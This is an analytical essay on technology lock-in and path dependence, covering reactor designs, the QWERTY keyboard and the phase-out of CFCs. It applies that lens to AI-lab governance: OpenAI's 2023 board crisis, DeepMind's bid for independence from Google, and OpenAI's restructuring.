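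### Did a better reactor lose?

Cowan's history makes a good case that naval and government support gave light water its advantage, but a weaker case that light water was worse than its rivals. Cowan's statement that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies" reports expert opinion, though engineers did have reasons for that opinion. A large graphite core heats up slowly when cooling fails, which gives operators more time to respond, and Canada's heavy-water stations ran very reliably in the 1970s.

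Other evidence points the opposite way. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965, but it didn't supply power until 1983. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain, Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it after about ten years. These failures may reflect inexperience more than bad design. Nobody built the rival designs in the same numbers or with the same money as light-water reactors, so we can only guess how they would have performed. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes well beyond this evidence when it asserts that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical".

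Light water may not have had the early lead in civilian power. Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years. France built several before switching to light water in 1969, and Britain later followed with a light-water station. So two countries with a lead in one technology gave it up for another. Light water's advantages were the US Navy's experience and American money, which outweighed the number of civilian plants already running elsewhere.

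### The typist's memory

The keyboard's history is simpler than the reactor's but more bitterly disputed. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter kept jamming when its metal typebars struck one another. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

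At that point QWERTY could easily have lost. Inventors had found ways to make typewriters without typebars, which removed the original reason for the layout. Some of these machines had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was first taught on Remington's keyboard. Offices then had more reason to buy typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists had more reason to learn the keyboard that many offices had. Each new QWERTY typist or machine therefore made the next one more likely. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while typists had to relearn a habit, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

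David explained why the industry settled on one keyboard, but he also argued that it was the "wrong system". August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented a different layout in the 1930s. David cited wartime Navy experiments in which typists retrained on that layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of their training within ten days of full-time work.

### The reply of Liebowitz and Margolis

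The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they retold their search for the Navy report. After several national libraries had failed to find it, the economists got a copy from a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

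| Trial | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Comparison with QWERTY training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours | 18 typists gained 28%, but the testers scored them differently |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 typists needed over 100 hours to regain their old speed | 10 matched typists then improved faster on QWERTY |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists were 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours | None |
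| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours | None |

The Navy trial scored its two groups differently, in a way that favored the Dvorak keyboard. For the Dvorak group, the testers compared each typist's first and last scores. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later researcher, ran the trial himself.

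That later researcher was Earle Strong, who directed the trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. His trial is the best evidence against switching because it matched the two groups and gave both more practice. But Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters object to Strong's role and accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of fudging facts themselves. Even so, the two small trials from the 1970s found retraining about as slow as Strong did, and studies of hand and finger movements put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points.

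The Navy's figure was also implausibly good. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would earn back the cost at least 23 times in a year. David's answer was that firms rarely pay for general training because workers can take the skill to another employer. That is a good reason to avoid training that pays off over two years, but hardly a reason to avoid training that pays off in ten days, since most typists would have to leave almost at once for the employer to lose money.

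Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. Newspapers of 1888 and 1889 reported many typing contests, and Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. Computers later made it easy to change the layout, apart from the retraining, but few people did, which suggests that Dvorak's advantage is small. This doesn't show that QWERTY is the best possible keyboard, because a modest gain might not justify a hundred hours of practice for someone who already types.

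Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the same idea in laboratory markets and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists". The result is suggestive at best, because people in an experiment can probably coordinate much more easily than thousands of offices and typing schools.

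Video recorders are a better test because the early leader lost. Sony began selling its Betamax machines in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with a larger cassette that could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis think buyers chose the product they preferred, despite Betamax's head start.

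### When a persistent choice is a mistake

Their more lasting contribution is a distinction between three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists, but it does no harm. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
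- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was better, and they still did not take it.

Only the third degree of path dependence is an avoidable error. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets, because anyone who knows of a better technology can profit by promoting it. The owner of the better technology can sell cheaply to the first customers and recover the money from later ones. General Electric did almost exactly this at Oyster Creek, but the example also shows the limit of the argument, because any firm that can afford the early losses can do the same, even if its design isn't the best.

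Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of getting everyone to switch together, and conclude that no feasible improvement existed if that cost exceeds the benefit. This is reasonable accounting, but under their definition almost any bad outcome counts as efficient once coordination is hard enough. Their scepticism also applies mainly to private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conceded that "in nonmarket contexts less is known", and governments shaped the choice of reactor much more than ordinary buyers did.

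For a safety intervention, the test is whether the people in charge knew of a safer course at the time and could afford it. Leaded petrol in the 1920s comes closest to an avoidable error, since its makers had been warned of the danger and knew of other cures for knock. QWERTY does not meet the test, because nobody has shown that a clearly better keyboard was available. The choice of light-water reactors over gas-cooled or heavy-water ones looks like second degree at worst, because nobody in 1963 could know which design would prove safest after decades of use.

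But an industry locked into a technology can still make it safer. As reactors grew in the 1960s, engineers realised that a large core could melt through its containment building if the cooling failed, and American regulators adopted stricter rules for emergency cooling in the early 1970s. The country was by then thoroughly committed to light-water reactors.

By the same test, an AI lab's release of a flawed model was unfortunate if no available test could have found the flaw, but an avoidable error if the lab's own staff had found it and a month's delay was feasible. Timing matters because Liebowitz and Margolis also count improvements that were feasible in the past and no longer are. Directors may be right that changing course today isn't worth it, but they may be in that position because they passed up an easy chance to do so two years earlier.

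### How governments removed CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were at least as entrenched as any keyboard layout. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol sprays, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

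In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty. Industrialised countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Because the treaty started with a partial cut, nobody had to justify a total ban with the evidence available in 1987.

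Substitutes made this possible, though most were not ready in advance. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world's CFC supply, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986 and said that it could have alternatives in about five years if there was a market for them, which the treaty then created. It also helped that governments had few producers to deal with and that DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs.

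The treaty dealt with competitive pressure as well as lock-in, because it required cuts from every major rival. A company that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost its customers to competitors. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so companies gained little by moving production abroad. From 1990, a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

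Like CFCs, frontier AI has few leading producers. It differs in that a lab like Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, and a customer who loses one model can switch to another that may be no safer. Even under a binding agreement, the lab would need a product it could safely sell in the meantime.

Switching took time or money in all these cases. Typists needed a hundred hours of practice, a new reactor design needed a run of expensive early plants, and refrigerator makers had to redesign their machines. But it is hard to find people who permanently kept something they knew was worse when they could afford to replace it, so that kind of lock-in is rarer than the popular keyboard story suggests. Even so, rich countries took 22 years after Molina and Rowland's warning to end CFC production, which would be too slow if a danger from AI developed in months.

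## OpenAI's board tries to replace its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, against the company, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. The witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, and several had fortunes or reputations at stake. The text messages and memos in evidence are probably more reliable than anyone's memory.

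### A board that answered to no investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work better than people, benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure was meant "to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said they may properly dismiss the chief executive if they decide that he is not advancing that mission.

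OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three did not (McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo). Any four could replace the chief executive, and the investors had no vote.

OpenAI grew rapidly in the year before the board dismissed Altman. In 2022 it was still trying to reach $100 million in revenue, Microsoft's condition for investing another $10 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A year later Altman told a developers' conference that 100 million people used it every week, and the press reported that OpenAI's revenue was about $1.3 billion a year.

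Microsoft had also paid its $10 billion, bringing its total investment to $13 billion. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft would receive 49% of OpenAI's profits, while the nonprofit would get 2% until the outside investors had collected their promised returns. Musk's lawyers valued those returns at $261 billion. Microsoft also had a licence to use everything OpenAI developed short of AGI.

Each company now needed the other. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the investment was a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion. OpenAI in turn relied on Microsoft's machines. Altman testified that after ChatGPT came out, the company needed far more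 computing power for research and for the models the public was using (Lopatto, 2026).

Employees had a lot to lose too. When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI was about to let staff sell some of their shares to outside investors, in a deal that reportedly valued the company at around $86 billion. Many of them expected the sale to make them rich.

### What the directors knew

The complaints about Altman began before ChatGPT's release. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, wrote a list of criticisms that she apparently shared with him. One was that the company's most-cited goal was the $100 million in revenue and that Altman thought "it didn't matter how we got to this number" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

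Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He did not call this planning, because removal was not feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025). That moment came after several directors left for unrelated reasons.

The remaining directors had been arguing with Altman about oversight for months. They considered adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse, since D'Angelo's company did not train competing models and D'Angelo had recently become a more active director. The board also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's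 start-up investment fund, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company.

Musk's lawyers asked McCauley about six incidents, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board
- his statement that the company's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time
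- his failure to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that had not gone through a joint safety review
- his failure to tell them before ChatGPT's release
- a false account of what McCauley had said about whether Toner should leave the board
- his claim that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Toner testified that no single incident had caused the dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour involving his candour and his resistance to oversight.

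In the autumn of 2023 the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job without checking it with the colleague who had told her. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. When a lawyer asked why he had not contacted the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. In the memo, he suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of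 no discussion about following this up.

At least one of the accusations has better support. Murati testified under oath that Altman had given her a false account of the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo (Peters, 2026). The directors did not commission an independent inquiry, which could have taken statements from Murati, Kwon and Altman within a few days.

### From the dismissal to the return

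On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day. He testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it" and that they said it was too late to stop. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

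Nadella had no warning. He told the court that somebody should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its strategic partner. He asked the directors for specifics but could not get clear answers, and he concluded that it was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

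By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new company that could employ Altman's team. In testimony reported by California Insider, Nadella said he did not want Altman and Brockman to start their own firm or recruiters to lure away the staff. He was also trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue.

That weekend the directors briefly considered a merger in which Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach, but he remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. He opposed the idea. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. The merger would have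 given the board the experienced management team it badly needed, but it would also have put OpenAI's staff under a rival's leadership.

After the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's executives told it at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She was arguably right under OpenAI's founding documents, because the mission was to benefit humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive. But many people at the company had spent years building it, and its collapse would have cost them a great deal of money.

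The two sides spent Sunday negotiating. Altman complained to Murati that the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati was by then trying to bring him back herself. That night the directors publicly stood by their decision to remove him and replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati asking whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. He offered to "just walk away if that helps".

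Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors brought them back and resigned. The number of signatures rose quickly, from nearly 600 in ABC News's count to about 700, or almost 90% of the company, in Fortune's (2023), and eventually passed 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Some investors were reportedly taking legal advice about suing the board.

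Microsoft was discussing the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a message to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. That was about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft never had to pay it, because late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board.

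D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and other insiders had asked Nadella about possible directors. He objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested others, one of whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella pointed out in court that the board could have ignored his advice.

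### Why the board gave way

Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Piedmont Exedra reported that he called the vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. He owned about $4 billion in OpenAI shares at the time, so his motives deserve some suspicion, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He had the same shares when he voted for the dismissal, which counts slightly in his favour, but he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he probably didn't think he was risking much.

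#### Staff shares and Microsoft's computers

The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could give them nearly everything they needed to carry on: supercomputers, a licence to OpenAI's technology and money. Nadella made the same point in court when he said that if OpenAI collapsed, the technology "all just doesn't disappear". A smaller investor could have complained, but could not have taken on the company's staff within a weekend.

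The shares gave employees a reason to use this threat. If 700 people made up nearly 90% of the staff, OpenAI employed about 780. Lightcap's lower figure of $25 billion averages roughly $32 million each. A few founders and early employees must have owned far more and most people far less, but even a small fraction of the average would be a large sum for an ordinary employee. Supporting the board put that money at risk, while Microsoft was at least considering compensating them for the loss. Commercial lock-in here worked through two groups that depended on OpenAI, its staff and its supplier Microsoft.

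Users and business customers had much less to do with it. They hardly appear in the testimony, apart from Nadella's efforts to reassure Microsoft's customers. They mattered mainly indirectly, because ChatGPT's popularity had made OpenAI's shares valuable and its staff famous.

#### What the signatures meant

Employees were loyal to Altman, and hundreds said so publicly. But the letter makes that loyalty look greater than it was, because people also signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. She believed that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for Altman to return (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

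Campbell was in much the same position as a buyer in Arthur's model who prefers technology B but takes A because so many others have chosen it. Once enough colleagues seemed ready to leave, an employee who cared about safety had to choose between OpenAI under Altman and an almost empty OpenAI under the board. Each signature made the second option look worse. A secret ballot on whether Altman should be chief executive might have been much closer if nobody had been threatening to leave.

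There was also some pressure to sign, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, who refused. He agreed that the board should resign, but his main objection was that the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, suggested that a large share of those who did not sign had left within six months. That is consistent with retaliation, but equally with people leaving because they disliked the company's direction.

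#### Poor preparation

The strongest alternative to the lock-in explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They explained it publicly in one vague sentence and surprised Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI ran on. Sutskever, one of the directors, said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

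Better preparation might have changed Murati's behaviour more than anyone else's. The directors had chosen her as interim chief executive and had relied heavily on her evidence, yet Toner said she seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati apparently told the board she would not serve unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have legitimized it herself, saying, "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." A more careful board would have found out before the vote whether its chosen successor supported it.

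But a better explanation alone would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied most of the evidence herself. On the Sunday night she told Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons", and she kept working for his return. Nadella heard some of the accusations and found them unconvincing. He suspected jealousy or poor communication.

Preparation would also have required the directors to tell more people, which they feared. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions, consulting Microsoft or a law firm could have ended the attempt before the vote. Secrecy helped the directors dismiss him, but it left them with almost no allies afterwards.

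#### Was safety the motive?

Some of the main participants say safety had little to do with the attempt to replace Altman. Murati described her criticisms as "completely management related". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying her problem was "Sam creating chaos".

OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm reported in March 2024 that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board had led to it (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary, which also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry and without letting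 Altman respond.

These findings deserve weight because the firm interviewed the people involved soon after the events. But OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

Safety seems to have mattered to the board's decision. Of McCauley's six incidents, three concerned safety reviews and a fourth the appointment of a safety expert. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. The directors probably thought they could no longer find out whether a product might cause a disaster, because they learned about the company's safety work largely through Altman. They probably did not think any particular product was about to cause one.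 Being unable to find out was still a safety problem for a board whose job was to oversee a dangerous technology, even if no model had yet hurt anyone. It was also much harder to explain to 780 employees than a dangerous model would have been.

This makes the episode weaker evidence about safety interventions in general. Staff who were willing to abandon the board over an unexplained complaint about candour might have behaved differently if the board had shown them that a model was dangerous. But the episode is still good evidence about whether a board can use its legal power when most of the staff and the main supplier oppose it.

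Lock-in and poor preparation probably both mattered, and each made the other worse. A well-prepared board might have kept Murati on its side and persuaded Nadella to wait. If the company's shares had been worthless and Microsoft had not been involved, an unprepared board would still have faced angry employees, but they would have had nowhere to take the technology. OpenAI's directors could not survive their mistakes when the staff could leave together within days.

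### Would the same vote have held before ChatGPT?

The obvious comparison is with November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

| | November 2022 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | None | 100 million |
| Revenue | Working towards $100 million | About $1.3 billion a year |
| Microsoft's investment | $3 billion | $13 billion |
| Directors | 9 | 6 |

By the first three measures, the board should have found it easier to hold out in 2022. The staff had less money at stake, and few people outside the industry would have noticed a change of chief executive. Microsoft had less to protect and had not yet agreed to invest the $10 billion.

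OpenAI's earlier history offers some support for this. Musk was its biggest financial backer when he fell out with the other founders over control, and he left the board in 2018. Altman testified that Musk's departure raised questions about how OpenAI would get funding, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI survived that, and it also survived when a group of its senior people left to found Anthropic. These are only partial precedents for removing a popular chief executive, because most of the staff didn't threaten to leave in either case.

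But lock-in had already begun by 2022. The 2021 agreement gave Microsoft the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during its term, except AGI. By April 2022 Nadella was preparing the $10 billion investment and worrying about how much Microsoft would depend on OpenAI. In October 2022 Brockman was looking for investors to join a share sale. If the directors had dismissed Altman in November 2022, Microsoft could still have offered his team jobs and computers, though it would have had less reason to.

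OpenAI had no such partner before 2019. A vote then would very likely have stood, because there were no investors to protest. But OpenAI also had little technology that could do much harm, and the directors who later voted against Altman would have had almost nothing to accuse him of. Even in November 2022 they would have lacked most of their case, since at least four of McCauley's six incidents happened at ChatGPT's release or later. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale, because the directors collected their evidence during the same year that acting on it became so difficult.

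The board's size was an even simpler obstacle. In November 2022 it also included the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Musk, so the four directors who later dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. Zilis might have provided one, since she testified to the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it, but that concern could not have influenced a vote held before the release. Sutskever, who knew his colleagues, thought removing Altman was not feasible.

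If the board had voted to remove Altman earlier, the decision would probably have had a better chance of lasting, but the vote would probably have failed. Altman's critics had a majority only after Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis left during 2023, and Microsoft had already committed its $10 billion that January.

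## Changing a lab's legal structure after it has grown: DeepMind and OpenAI

A restructuring can outlast a change of leader because it determines the next leader's powers. But it needs more people's consent, and owners and investors seldom give up rights without getting something in return. After Google bought DeepMind, a British AI lab, DeepMind spent years asking for more independence, and Google refused. OpenAI tried to free its business from its nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general.

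### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hal Hodson in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered it cash and computing power.

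In the year before the sale, the two companies also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, citing Hodson's article, reported that the contract prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The founders won this unusual concession from Google while they could still refuse to sell.

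After the sale, DeepMind's founders wanted a stronger legal separation from Google. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, drew on a Wall Street Journal story to describe two of their proposals. One would have partly spun DeepMind out as a separate company, and the other would have given it the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders reportedly argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. In *Supremacy* (2024), a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, journalist Parmy Olson writes that they called one version of their plan a "global interest company".

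Google replied that giving DeepMind more independence made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which was much less than the lab's managers had asked for.

DeepMind had almost no customers outside its parent group. Its accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, when its parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. It made a small profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other companies in the group. The lock-in therefore came from its owner, which relied on DeepMind's work and supplied its money and computers. To leave, DeepMind would have had to find another backer of the same size or persuade Google to keep funding research that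 Google no longer controlled.

Taken literally, Google's objection is weak, because the money was already spent whether or not DeepMind became independent. But Google would have given up control of DeepMind's future results, which looked far more valuable in 2021 than in 2014 because DeepMind had just shown that its AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of proteins. Each year of successful research therefore gave Google more reason to refuse. It might have refused in 2015 too, though the length of the talks suggests that it was willing to consider the idea.

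Independence would not necessarily have made DeepMind safer. An independent lab still has to pay for computing power, and OpenAI, which was never part of a larger company, came to depend on Microsoft for it. The nonprofit structure would mainly have given outsiders a say in what happened to the technology.

Google later drew DeepMind further into its main business. It merged the lab with its other main AI research group in 2023, and the combined unit builds the Gemini models that Google sells. Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge, said his primary focus was delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap". Employees told Fortune (2026) of a "background pressure" of things moving to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting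 and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, though any such autonomy now depends largely on Google's goodwill.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the plan to remove it

OpenAI's founders kept legal control when they first took investors' money. The for-profit subsidiary they created in 2019 capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

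In 2024, less than a year after the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI had not converted within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank announced that it would invest up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, these terms put up to $26.6 billion at risk, about seven times OpenAI's reported revenue for 2024.

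Elon Musk asked a federal court in November 2024 to block OpenAI's restructuring plan, and the judge declined the following March. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief criticising OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots. The same month a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its lawyers still disputed the petition, telling Bonta ten days later in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it "advances serious misconceptions".

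Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her own review in October 2024. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Elected officials have a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with both offices when it announced the change. The campaigners probably helped by supplying arguments and publicity, but they could not have stopped the plan by themselves. Either attorney general could have delayed it beyond the investors' deadlines by going to court.

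SoftBank did not withdraw after the reversal. This suggests that investors most needed ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. They got those, and the nonprofit could keep control without OpenAI losing the funding.

### What the attorneys general won

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 22.5% in 2026, though its value had by then risen to nearly $200 billion.

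The foundation doesn't need a majority of the shares to control the company. It holds a special class, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Its written approval is also necessary before the company can change its mission, sell its main assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors. Clause by clause, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's parallel statement had the following effect on the safeguards:

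| Safeguard | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board controlled it directly | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Kept, but less direct |
| Power to halt a release | A safety committee of the nonprofit's board held it | The same committee holds it, backed by a contract with the company | Kept |
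| Directors' duty on safety and security | To the mission | To the mission alone | Kept |
| Directors' duty on other business | To the mission | To weigh the mission against shareholders' returns | Weakened |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | Lost |
| Safety chair who is not a company director | No separate company board existed | The chair can attend all the company's board meetings and see its directors' papers | Gained |
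| State supervision | General powers over charities | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of major changes | Gained |

The duty on safety and security is unusually strict for a public benefit corporation, because OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' returns when they decide a safety or security question. The safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. But OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as a safety question, and almost any decision to release a model is also a commercial one.

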